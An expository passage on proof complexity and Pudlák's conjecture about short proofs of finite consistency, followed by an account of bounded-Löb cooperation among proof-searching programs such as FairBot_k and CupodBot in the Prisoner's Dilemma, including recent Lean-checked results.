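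In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as a polynomial-time algorithm whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. A string w is a proof of φ if the algorithm outputs φ when given w. This definition is general enough to cover truth tables and the usual systems of axioms and rules. It also covers set theory, if we let a proof of φ be a set-theoretic proof that φ is a tautology.

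**Theorem (Cook–Reckhow).** Some propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP = coNP.

If some propositional proof system has a polynomial-size proof of every tautology, those proofs are short certificates, so the set of tautologies is in NP. Since that set is coNP-complete, every coNP set is in NP, and taking complements gives NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and these certificates can serve as the proofs of such a system.

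A proof system is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system, where the polynomial may depend on the other system. It need not have short proofs of all tautologies. If NP = coNP, some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, and that system is optimal. Nobody knows whether the existence of an optimal system implies NP = coNP.

### Finite consistency as a family of tautologies

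For any fixed n, we can express Con_T(n) as a propositional formula. One group of variables stands for the bits of a candidate proof. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, each symbol takes five bits, so a proof of 1,000 symbols takes 5,000 variables. A second group records the run of the algorithm that checks proofs in T. That algorithm runs in polynomial time, so polynomially many variables are enough. The formula expresses that if the second group correctly records a run on the first, that run does not accept a proof of a contradiction.

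As in the argument for the verification overhead, a record is correct if each small group of its bits has a permitted form, so the whole formula has polynomial size. This formula, which we call τ_n, is a tautology exactly when Con_T(n) is true. Con_T(n) has only about log n symbols, but τ_n has at least n, because it has separate variables for every position in the candidate proof.

### The 1989 theorem

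Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional proof systems, the consistency of first order theories and the complexity of computations*, connected the two questions.

**Theorem (Krajíček and Pudlák).** An optimal propositional proof system exists exactly when some theory S has, for every theory T, polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n).

Pudlák's conjecture is therefore equivalent to the statement that no optimal proof system exists. *Proof complexity and arithmetic* proves both directions.

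Suppose first that P is an optimal proof system. Let S be S^1_2 with the added axiom that P is sound, meaning that every formula with a proof in P is a tautology.

1. Take any theory T. Adding the tautologies τ_n for T to P as axioms gives another proof system, in which each τ_n has a very short proof.
2. Since P is optimal, each τ_n also has a polynomial-length proof in P.
3. S can verify that proof and use its extra axiom to conclude that τ_n is a tautology. Con_T(n) follows by a short argument.

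For the other direction, suppose S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every theory. Let P be the proof system in which a proof of φ is an S-proof of "φ is a tautology". P is sound, because if some assignment made φ false, S would also prove that it did, and so would be inconsistent. To show that P is optimal, let Q be any other proof system and let w be a Q-proof of φ with m symbols.

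1. Let T be S^1_2 with the axiom that Q is sound. T is consistent, since its axioms are true.
2. T can verify w and conclude, in polynomially many symbols, that φ is a tautology.
3. Now argue in S. If φ were not a tautology, some assignment would make it false, and T could check that assignment too. T would then have a contradiction of at most m^d symbols, for some fixed d.
4. S has a polynomial-length proof of Con_T(m^d), so S proves that φ is a tautology in polynomially many symbols. This is a proof of φ in P.

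The second half explains why a consistency statement can help prove tautologies unrelated to logic. If S can prove that there is no short proof of a contradiction in a theory that assumes Q is sound, then S can use Q's proofs without making that assumption itself.

A reasoner also has to find its proofs. A proof system P is p-optimal if, for every proof system Q, a polynomial-time algorithm translates Q-proofs into P-proofs. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a p-optimal system exists exactly when there is a theory S such that, for every theory T, a polynomial-time algorithm constructs S-proofs of Con_T(n) from n.

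### Why the conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP

If NP = coNP, an optimal proof system exists, so by the 1989 theorem some theory S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every theory. Pudlák's conjecture therefore implies NP ≠ coNP. It also implies P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Reversing the answers of a polynomial-time algorithm solves the complementary problem, so if P = NP, then NP = coNP.

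Pudlák also constructs S directly. If NP = coNP, every true sentence Con_T(n) has a certificate of length polynomial in n. S has these true sentences as axioms, each followed by a string of redundant clauses such as "or 0 = 1". The clauses encode the certificate and make the axiom long enough for an algorithm to check it in polynomial time. S proves Con_T(n) by stating the axiom and removing the redundant clauses.

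This theory need not be PA or any other theory a reasoner already uses. Even if NP = coNP, PA might lack short proofs of Con_{PA+Con(PA)}(n) because it can't prove that the certificates are reliable. A lower bound for a single theory such as PA would therefore show only that the theory does not prove NP = coNP. To conclude that NP ≠ coNP, we need a version of the conjecture that covers every S.

The conjecture also implies NE ≠ coNE, which is at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP. NE is defined like NP, except that the certificate for an input of m symbols may have up to 2^(c·m) symbols, for some constant c. According to *Oracle with P=NP∩coNP, but no Many-One Completeness in UP, DisjNP, and DisjCoNP* (2022), Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that an optimal proof system exists if NE = coNE. Writing n in binary takes about log n digits, and a certificate exponential in the number of digits is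 polynomial in n. NE = coNE would therefore give polynomial-length certificates for true finite consistency statements.

### Stronger theories that do have short proofs

A theory S can have short proofs of the finite consistency of S plus an axiom that S can't prove. Pavel Hrubeš showed this for every sequential theory S with finitely many axioms. For any extension T of S, however strong, Hrubeš constructed a true sentence φ that T can't prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S + φ.

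The sentence φ is a variant of Rosser's. It is equivalent to the statement that for every T-proof of φ, S has a proof of ¬φ that is at most exponentially longer. The finite consistency of S + φ amounts to the claim that S has no proof of ¬φ of at most n symbols, and S can prove this as follows:

1. S checks every string of fewer than log n symbols and finds that none is a T-proof of φ. There are only polynomially many such strings.
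2. Suppose S had a proof of ¬φ of at most n symbols. Any T-proof of φ has at least log n symbols, so the proof of ¬φ is at most exponentially longer. φ therefore holds.
3. S can carry out this reasoning as a short proof of φ, so S would have both φ and ¬φ as theorems, and hence a contradiction of polynomial length.
4. S has a short proof that no such contradiction exists.

Step 2 has no counterpart for Con(S), because a proof of ¬Con(S) does not lead to a contradiction in S of any known length. The truth-definition method stopped at the same point.

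Hrubeš's sentence is artificial, but Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example in slow consistency, which Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced. Its definition uses a sequence of increasingly fast-growing functions that starts with F_0(n) = n + 1. Each later function applies the previous one n + 1 times, starting from n, so F_1(n) = 2n + 1 and F_2(n) = 2^(n+1)·(n + 1) − 1. The sequence continues through the infinite ordinals. For example, F_ω(n) = F_(n+1)(n). The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and F_ε₀ is the first function in the sequence that PA cannot prove total.

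The slow consistency statement for PA is "for every x, if F_ε₀(x) is defined, then IΣ_x is consistent". It is weaker than Con(PA), but PA still cannot prove it.

Freund and Pakhomov showed that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA with slow consistency added. Their argument has two parts:

1. IΣ₁ proves, for all x at once, that if F_ε₀ has a value at x, then the extended theory has no contradiction of at most x symbols.
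2. For each n, PA proves in polynomially many symbols that F_ε₀ has a value at n. The value itself is far too large to write down.

The second part adapts Gerhard Gentzen's proof of transfinite induction, which resembles the method of shortening definable cuts. The result also holds for a slow form of reflection that lets PA prove a new function total. This function eventually exceeds every function PA proves total on its own, so PA has short proofs of finite consistency for a substantially stronger theory.

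These examples rule out any version of the conjecture in which every unprovable axiom makes finite consistency hard to prove, but they are not evidence that Con(PA) behaves the same way. Freund and Pakhomov prove that part 1 becomes false if we replace slow consistency with Con(PA), so their method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture. The method fails even for a variant of slow consistency that covers IΣ_(x+2) instead of IΣ_x.

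### Disjoint NP pairs and search problems

Pudlák bases the conjecture partly on experience with particular proof systems. Allowing more complex formulas in proofs usually seems to make a system more efficient, and logicians have proved this for some weak systems. Since formulas can apparently become more expressive without limit, he expects that proof systems can also become more efficient without limit. He acknowledges that nobody can currently support such conjectures formally, and studies how they relate to one another.

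One related conjecture concerns disjoint NP pairs, which are pairs of NP sets with no member in common. Alexander Razborov associated such a pair with every proof system P. Each member of either set consists of a formula φ and a length limit m. In the first set, φ has a proof in P of at most m symbols, and in the second, some assignment makes φ false. The sets are disjoint because P proves only tautologies.

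A disjoint NP pair is complete if every other disjoint NP pair can be translated into it by a polynomial-time algorithm that maps each set into the corresponding set. If the proof system P is optimal, its pair is complete. Pudlák conjectures that no complete pair exists, which would imply that no optimal proof system exists.

Another of Pudlák's main conjectures concerns total search problems. In these problems, such as finding a proper factor of a composite number, every input has a short solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. He conjectures that for every theory T, some total search problem does not reduce to any that T proves total. Equivalently, there is no total search problem that all the others reduce to.

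Consistent sentences also give rise to total search problems. Suppose Φ is a consistent sentence of the form "for all x₁, …, x_k, φ", where φ has no quantifiers. Then any finite list of instances of φ has an assignment of truth values that makes them all true, and finding it is a total search problem. Pudlák proved that every total search problem reduces to one of this kind. He does not know whether the conjecture about search problems implies the one about proof systems, or the reverse.

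Both follow the same idea and imply a weaker conjecture about finite reflection. Finite reflection for T says that if T proves in at most n symbols that a certificate of a certain kind exists, then one does exist. The weaker conjecture is that for every S there is a T for which no polynomial-time algorithm constructs S-proofs of these statements. Titus Dose's *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) reports that Erfan Khaniki proved the weaker conjecture holds exactly when either the tautologies or the satisfiable formulas have no p-optimal proof system.

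Every satisfiable formula has a short proof of its satisfiability, namely a satisfying assignment, but other proofs may be easier to find. Pudlák's example is a formula stating that a number is composite. A satisfying assignment encodes a factor of the number, but a fast algorithm can confirm that the number is composite without finding a factor, so the formula can serve as its own proof.

### Results relative to oracles

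An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about some fixed set in one step. Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if every algorithm can consult the same oracle. If a statement is true relative to one oracle and false relative to another, no proof of this kind can settle it.

Pudlák's conjecture is such a statement. Christian Glaßer and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which no complete disjoint NP pair exists, so no optimal proof system exists either. By contrast, *An Oracle with no UP-Complete Sets, but NP=PSPACE* (2024) describes an oracle relative to which NP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. PSPACE contains the complement of each of its sets, so relative to this oracle NP = coNP and an optimal proof system exists.

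Relative to the 2024 oracle, some theory has polynomial-length proofs of every theory's finite consistency, but for at least one of those theories, no polynomial-time algorithm constructs the proofs. This follows from a result about UP, the class of NP problems in which no input has more than one certificate. If a p-optimal proof system existed, UP would have a complete set. UP has none relative to this oracle, so no proof system there is p-optimal.

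Glaßer and colleagues constructed another oracle relative to which a complete disjoint NP pair exists but an optimal proof system does not. Any proof that the two conjectures are equivalent would therefore need methods that fail relative to some oracles. Pudlák asked for more such separations in 2017, and Dose's paper and Khaniki's *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain* (2019) responded. The 2022 paper constructs an oracle relative to which neither disjoint NP pairs nor disjoint coNP pairs have a complete member. Both of Pudlák's main conjectures hold relative to this oracle, even though every problem that is in both NP and coNP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

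### VP ≠ VNP and the state of the problem

In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". NP ≠ coNP and Pudlák's conjecture each imply P ≠ NP, so both were also unproved at that date.

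In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP contains families of polynomials, such as the determinant of a matrix, that we can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent, which is the determinant's sum of products without the minus signs, is among the hardest families in VNP. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

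This does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary algorithms can do more than add and multiply. For example, they can examine the individual bits of a number, which might let them compute the permanent faster. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the corresponding statement about circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates is weaker than the claim that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this weaker statement.

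He gives an example of how different the two settings are. Deciding whether some input makes a simple two-layer circuit of "and" and "or" gates true is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is to decide whether a circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, which a randomised algorithm can do in polynomial time by trying random values.

VP ≠ VNP limits how quickly we can calculate a polynomial, whereas NP ≠ coNP would mean that in any given proof system, some tautologies have no short proof, however long we search for one. Proving P ≠ NP would not settle whether NP ≠ coNP, because all tautologies could have short proofs even if no fast algorithm could always find them.

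## Cooperation between programs that search for bounded proofs

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies when a short proof of a sentence would make that sentence true. Two programs can meet this condition if they read each other's code and search for proofs about each other before acting. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Duclaux and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the first player's payoff written first.

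| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So in a single round, two players who maximise their own payoffs both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

### Programs that read each other's code

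In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses C or D. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

One such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and form a program equilibrium, because if one player switches to any other program, the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and object that its cooperation is brittle, since two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs at all, even in ways that don't affect what they do.

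A more flexible program could simulate its opponent, but two programs that simply simulate each other never finish. Searching for proofs of limited length avoids this problem because the search always ends.

### FairBot_k against itself

FairBot_k cooperates exactly when it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. In this section the programs search for proofs in a sound theory T, one that proves only true sentences. FairBot_k therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

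It is harder to see what FairBot_k does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other does. The first copy therefore seems to need a proof that the second has a proof that the first has a proof, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain all of this, so it seems that both searches must fail and both copies must defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95 per cent expected defection.

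Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when k is large enough, for the same reason that a program prints "yes" when it searches for a proof that it will. If "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. T proves this implication for all k at once, so by bounded Löb, such a proof exists for large k and both copies find it.

Bounded Löb needs only the implication that if there is a short proof of cooperation, the programs cooperate. A proof of cooperation therefore does not have to contain the other program's proof, which would have to contain another, and so on, as in the regress argument. The self-referring sentence in Löb's argument replaces this endless nesting. Two copies both defect if they find no proof, but this happens only when k is too small for any suitable proof to fit, because they search every string of at most k symbols.

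The programs need not be identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". A short proof of "A and B" gives slightly longer proofs of A and of B. The second program finds the proof of A, the first finds the proof of B, and both cooperate. A short proof of "A and B" would thus make "A and B" true, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies again.

Two copies of FairBot_k also form a program equilibrium when k is large. A player could get a payoff above 2 only by defecting while FairBot_k cooperates, which never happens.

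CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of FairBot_k. It defects exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. With a limit of 10 symbols, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, a program that always defects, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10 symbols, but with a limit of 10^9 symbols it finds the proof and defects.

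Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other for large k, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than FairBot_k, since it cooperates when it finds no proof and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. For large k, Löb's theorem implies that two copies of either program take the action that the program takes when it finds a proof.

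### Opponents with different code and different limits

Besides bounded Löb, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019) contains a theorem about programs that need not resemble FairBot_k. Let G be an increasing function. A family of programs A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is G-fair if T proves, for every k and every opponent, that A_k cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with A_k. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code.

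**Theorem (Critch, roughly).** Suppose the verification overhead E is polynomial and G(ℓ) eventually exceeds E(c·ℓ) for every constant c. If the families A and B are G-fair, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m, n > r.

The extra allowance G(ℓ) matters when m and n are very different, because a proof about a program has to name that program. If m has ten million digits and n is one million, the code of A_m does not fit in n symbols. The Löb argument requires both search limits to leave room for verifying proofs whose length is a multiple of log m + log n. The limit of B_n is n + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of A_m's code. The n term covers the part due to log n, and G(ℓ) covers the part due to log m. The same holds for A_m with the roles reversed.

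Critch's theorem requires that T can prove the programs are fair. CupodBot is fair, but T cannot prove it. If there is a short proof that an opponent cooperates with CupodBot, then by soundness there is no proof that the opponent defects, so CupodBot cooperates. To prove this, T would have to rule out short proofs of false sentences for every k, which amounts to proving its own consistency. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to CupodBot, and two copies of CupodBot do not cooperate.

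Critch and colleagues also consider programs that act at random. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 for q = 0.99.

### The unbounded theory and its bounded counterparts

The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues cooperates if PA proves, with a proof of any length, that its opponent cooperates with it, so ordinary Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof of this result. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use theories that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA + Con(PA), because both theories include PA, which is enough for the Löb argument.

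FairBot is a modal agent, a program whose action depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. An algorithm can calculate the outcome for any two modal agents from the formulas that define them, without searching for proofs. Another modal agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates.

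The 2014 paper stated that all its tools have useful bounded versions and that its theorems hold for bounded agents with the right parameters. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues wrote that Critch's theorems covered only some matches between very simple bounded agents. Their paper adds matches with a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot_k.

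Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic could provide bounded versions of all modal agents. They asked for a bounded form of the whole logic of provability that tracks proof lengths, and for an algorithm to calculate how large k must be in each match. Work in 2026 has settled many individual matches but has not produced this general theory.

### Outcomes checked in Lean

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, covers nine programs in Lean. They form 45 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the project has a manually written, machine-checked proof for each outcome. The paper also describes a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem checked by Lean. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again on its own.

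In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to twelve programs and decided 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. The table shows the outcomes for six of the programs when they share a large k. Each outcome lists the action of the program on the left first. TitForTatBot simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and copies the opponent's action.

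| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | FairBot_k | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot_k | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, D | undecided |
| CIMCIC | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | undecided | C, C |

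Some of these outcomes hold for every k. For example, FairBot_k defects against DefectBot because a sound theory has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Others hold only when k is above a threshold that nobody has calculated. For instance, FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot once a proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits within k symbols.

Critch and colleagues had asked how populations containing FairBot_k evolve. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which any program with an above-average payoff became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and FairBot_k survived in every one. The outcomes of two pairings among these programs are undecided, and the simulation assumed that FairBot_k fails to find the proofs it needs in them. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation.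 When the researchers added two programs that defect if they find a proof that their opponent is FairBot_k or CupodBot, 97.5 per cent did.

### FairBot_k defects against its mirror image

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry suggests that the two programs choose opposite actions, but Critch and colleagues pointed out that swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them in the theory that the programs use. If the theory represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof about cooperation may be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection. One program's proof search could then succeed while the other's failed.

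Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap for their proof system S. Its axiom about the two action constants states that one is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which.

1. Take any proof in S and swap the two constants everywhere. The axioms of PA don't contain them, and the axiom about actions is still an axiom after the swap. The result is a proof of the swapped sentence with exactly the same number of symbols.
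2. Sentences about programs must change correctly too. A program's code is an ordinary number, which the swap would leave unchanged. S therefore refers to a program and its mirror image by a shared code number together with the two constants, whose order determines which program is meant. Swapping the constants turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CupodBot.
3. A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search succeeds against the mirror image of the opponent. Replacing both programs in a match with their mirror images reverses both actions.
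4. Suppose FairBot_k plays x against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays y. After the replacement, CupodBot plays the opposite of x against FairBot_k. But this is still a match between the same two programs, so CupodBot must also play y. Hence y is the opposite of x.
5. FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The only remaining possibility is that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates.

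For every k, FairBot_k defects against CupodBot, and CupodBot cooperates. FairBot_k searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols, so both searches fail.

The proof depends on the exact symmetry of S. In a theory that treats the two actions differently, step 1 may fail, so the argument doesn't settle the conjecture for every reasonable proof system.

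### DIMCID always defects

The program DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") is meant to protect itself from exploitation. It defects exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues presented its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved this answer wrong for large k.

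DIMCID searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. This is logically equivalent to the statement that at least one of the two programs defects.

1. Suppose p has a proof a little shorter than k symbols. A few more symbols turn it into a proof of "p or q", which DIMCID finds, so it defects. A short proof of p therefore makes p true.
2. T can prove this for all large k from DIMCID's code. By bounded Löb, p has a short proof for every sufficiently large k.
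3. DIMCID finds the resulting proof of "p or q" and defects.

The argument never uses q, so DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. An "if … then" statement in classical logic is true whenever its first part is false, and DIMCID makes the first part false by defecting. The original answer probably seemed obvious because CooperateBot never defects, but it misses this case. Because DIMCID defects, FairBot_k also defects against it for large k, which settles another open problem from the 2022 paper.

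CIMCIC's condition is also an "if … then" statement, but it leads to a different result. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. CIMCIC would find that proof and cooperate, so a sound theory has no short proof that CIMCIC defects.

### Payor's lemma with length limits

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies it to groups. Let x be "every member of the group cooperates". Each member cooperates exactly when it proves □x → x, which says that if x is provable, then x is true. If □x → x is provable, every member cooperates, so T proves □(□x → x) → x.

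**Lemma (Payor).** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), by propositional logic.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. T ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1 from line 3.
5. T ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3. The post estimates that it takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

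To add length limits, suppose each member searches for a proof of □_a x → x that is at most b symbols long, where a, b and x may all depend on k. Line 2 extends a proof of x by a few symbols, so b must exceed a by at least a multiple of log k. Line 4 requires the proof of line 3, whose length is a constant plus a multiple of log k, to fit within b symbols. Verifying that proof takes extra symbols, but the members don't need to find the verification, so it doesn't have to fit within b.

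This can lower the threshold enormously. Suppose the proof of line 3 has 1,000·log₂ k symbols and b = k. The proof fits once k is above about 14,000. For proofs of the same length, the Löb argument with a verification overhead of m^16 needed k above about 3 × 10^87.

However, the length limits weaken the protection against defectors. Without limits, if □x → x is provable, then so is x, by Löb's theorem. A member therefore never cooperates if anyone in its group defects. With limits, T proves □_a x → x even when x is false. Suppose one member is DefectBot, so that T has a short proof of "not x". T can then prove □_a x → x by proving Con_T(n) for some n slightly larger than a, which shows that x has no proof of at most a symbols.

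If that proof has at most about b symbols, the other members find it and cooperate with DefectBot. Lowering b below a would prevent this in some cases, but then line 2 would no longer work. The known lower bounds don't rule out a proof of Con_T(n) with fewer than n symbols, and whether S has such proofs is an open question. FairBot_k avoids this problem because it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound theory has no such proof of any length if the opponent defects.

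### Simulation with random stopping

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version of FairBot that uses no proofs. The program cooperates immediately with small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied the equilibria of simulation-based programs in 2025.

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually stops when one program cooperates immediately. Every earlier program in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.01, a chain has about 100 programs on average. If one player switches to DefectBot, the other cooperates one time in 100, so the player who switched earns 0.03 on average instead of 2.

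The method has no threshold for k and doesn't depend on what a theory can prove. The program sometimes cooperates with a defector, however, so it isn't completely protected from exploitation. It can be much faster than FairBot_k, which searches through all strings and so takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the Löb argument. If the programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But someone has to supply that proof, or a method for finding it quickly, and it has to fit the code of both programs. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version of FairBot_k with a better search method could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer.

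*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based versions of FairBot cooperate with each other, so designers don't all have to choose the same method. The simulation-based program either cooperates immediately or copies the other program's action, so it cooperates whenever the proof-based one does. A short proof that both programs cooperate would therefore cause them to cooperate, as it does for two copies of FairBot_k.

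## Proving that a bounded search will fail

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate because each search succeeds, but some other programs cooperate only because their search fails. FairBot_k can cooperate with such a program only if it proves, within its budget of k symbols, that the other program's search finds nothing. The proof system S of Duclaux and colleagues can always prove this by the finite check, but that proof is exponentially long. Whether a proof of at most k symbols exists depends on the search.

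### A failed search with no short proof of its failure

Duclaux and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that the proof doesn't always fit within the length limit. Their program AntiBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself.

1. Suppose the sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the sentence false. S proves only true sentences, so there is no such proof.
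2. AntiBot's search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, so the sentence is true.
3. A proof that the search fails becomes a proof of the sentence with a few extra symbols. By step 1, the proof of failure must therefore have nearly k symbols or more.

The sentence is a version of δ(k) from the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound. Like δ(k), it follows from Con_S(n) for some n polynomial in k, so it has a proof of polynomial length.

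When CIMCIC plays DefectBot, it is in the same position as AntiBot. To cooperate, it needs a proof that its own cooperation implies DefectBot's. Since DefectBot never cooperates, this amounts to a proof that CIMCIC defects.

### FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot

AntiBot searches for a proof of a sentence that turns out to be true. The required length of the proof of failure is harder to determine when a program instead searches for a proof of a sentence that S can easily refute. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot with budget k, and otherwise cooperates.

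FairBot_k is not CupodBot, so by soundness CupodTrollBot finds no proof that it is, and cooperates with FairBot_k for every k. The sentence FairBot_k tries to prove, "CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot_k", is therefore true. A proof of this sentence in S has to show that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

S can prove in relatively few symbols that the two codes differ. That doesn't prove the search will fail, because an inconsistent theory would also prove that they are the same. S must also prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. If CupodTrollBot compared the codes directly instead of searching for a proof, S could prove the result of the comparison, and FairBot_k would cooperate for large k.

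A sufficiently short proof of finite consistency would let FairBot_k cooperate. If S had a proof of at most k symbols that the codes are the same, adding the short proof that they differ would give a proof of a contradiction slightly longer than k symbols. So if S can prove Con_S(n) for n slightly above k, in slightly fewer than k symbols, FairBot_k finds the proof it needs.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a near-converse. If FairBot_k finds its proof, then for large k, S proves Con_S(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols, where O(log k) means at most a constant multiple of log k. The argument is as follows:

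1. FairBot_k's proof has at most k symbols and shows that CupodTrollBot cooperates. S can conclude from CupodTrollBot's code that its search failed.
2. Suppose S had a contradiction whose length was below k by a sufficient multiple of log k. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a few more symbols would give a proof that FairBot_k is CupodBot.
3. That proof would have at most k symbols, so CupodTrollBot would have found it. The contradiction therefore doesn't exist.

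S can carry out this reasoning in a few lines after FairBot_k's proof. Those lines must contain the number k written out, which accounts for the extra symbols.

If FairBot_k finds the proof, both programs cooperate and get 2 points each. If it doesn't, FairBot_k defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, so FairBot_k gets 3 points and CupodTrollBot loses 1. No one has proved that the outcome is the same for every large k.

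### The nine undecided pairings

The nine undecided pairings in the Lean project all depend on this kind of proof, and each involves either FairBot_k or CIMCIC. Three of the opponents are new here:

- **DBot** simulates its opponent against DefectBot and takes the opposite action.
- **EBot** defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result.
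- **DIMDID** defects if it finds a proof that its own defection implies its opponent's.

FairBot_k's undecided matches are against CupodTrollBot, DBot, EBot and DIMDID. Against DBot, FairBot_k has to prove that one of its own searches fails. DBot cooperates because FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, and FairBot_k defects there because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

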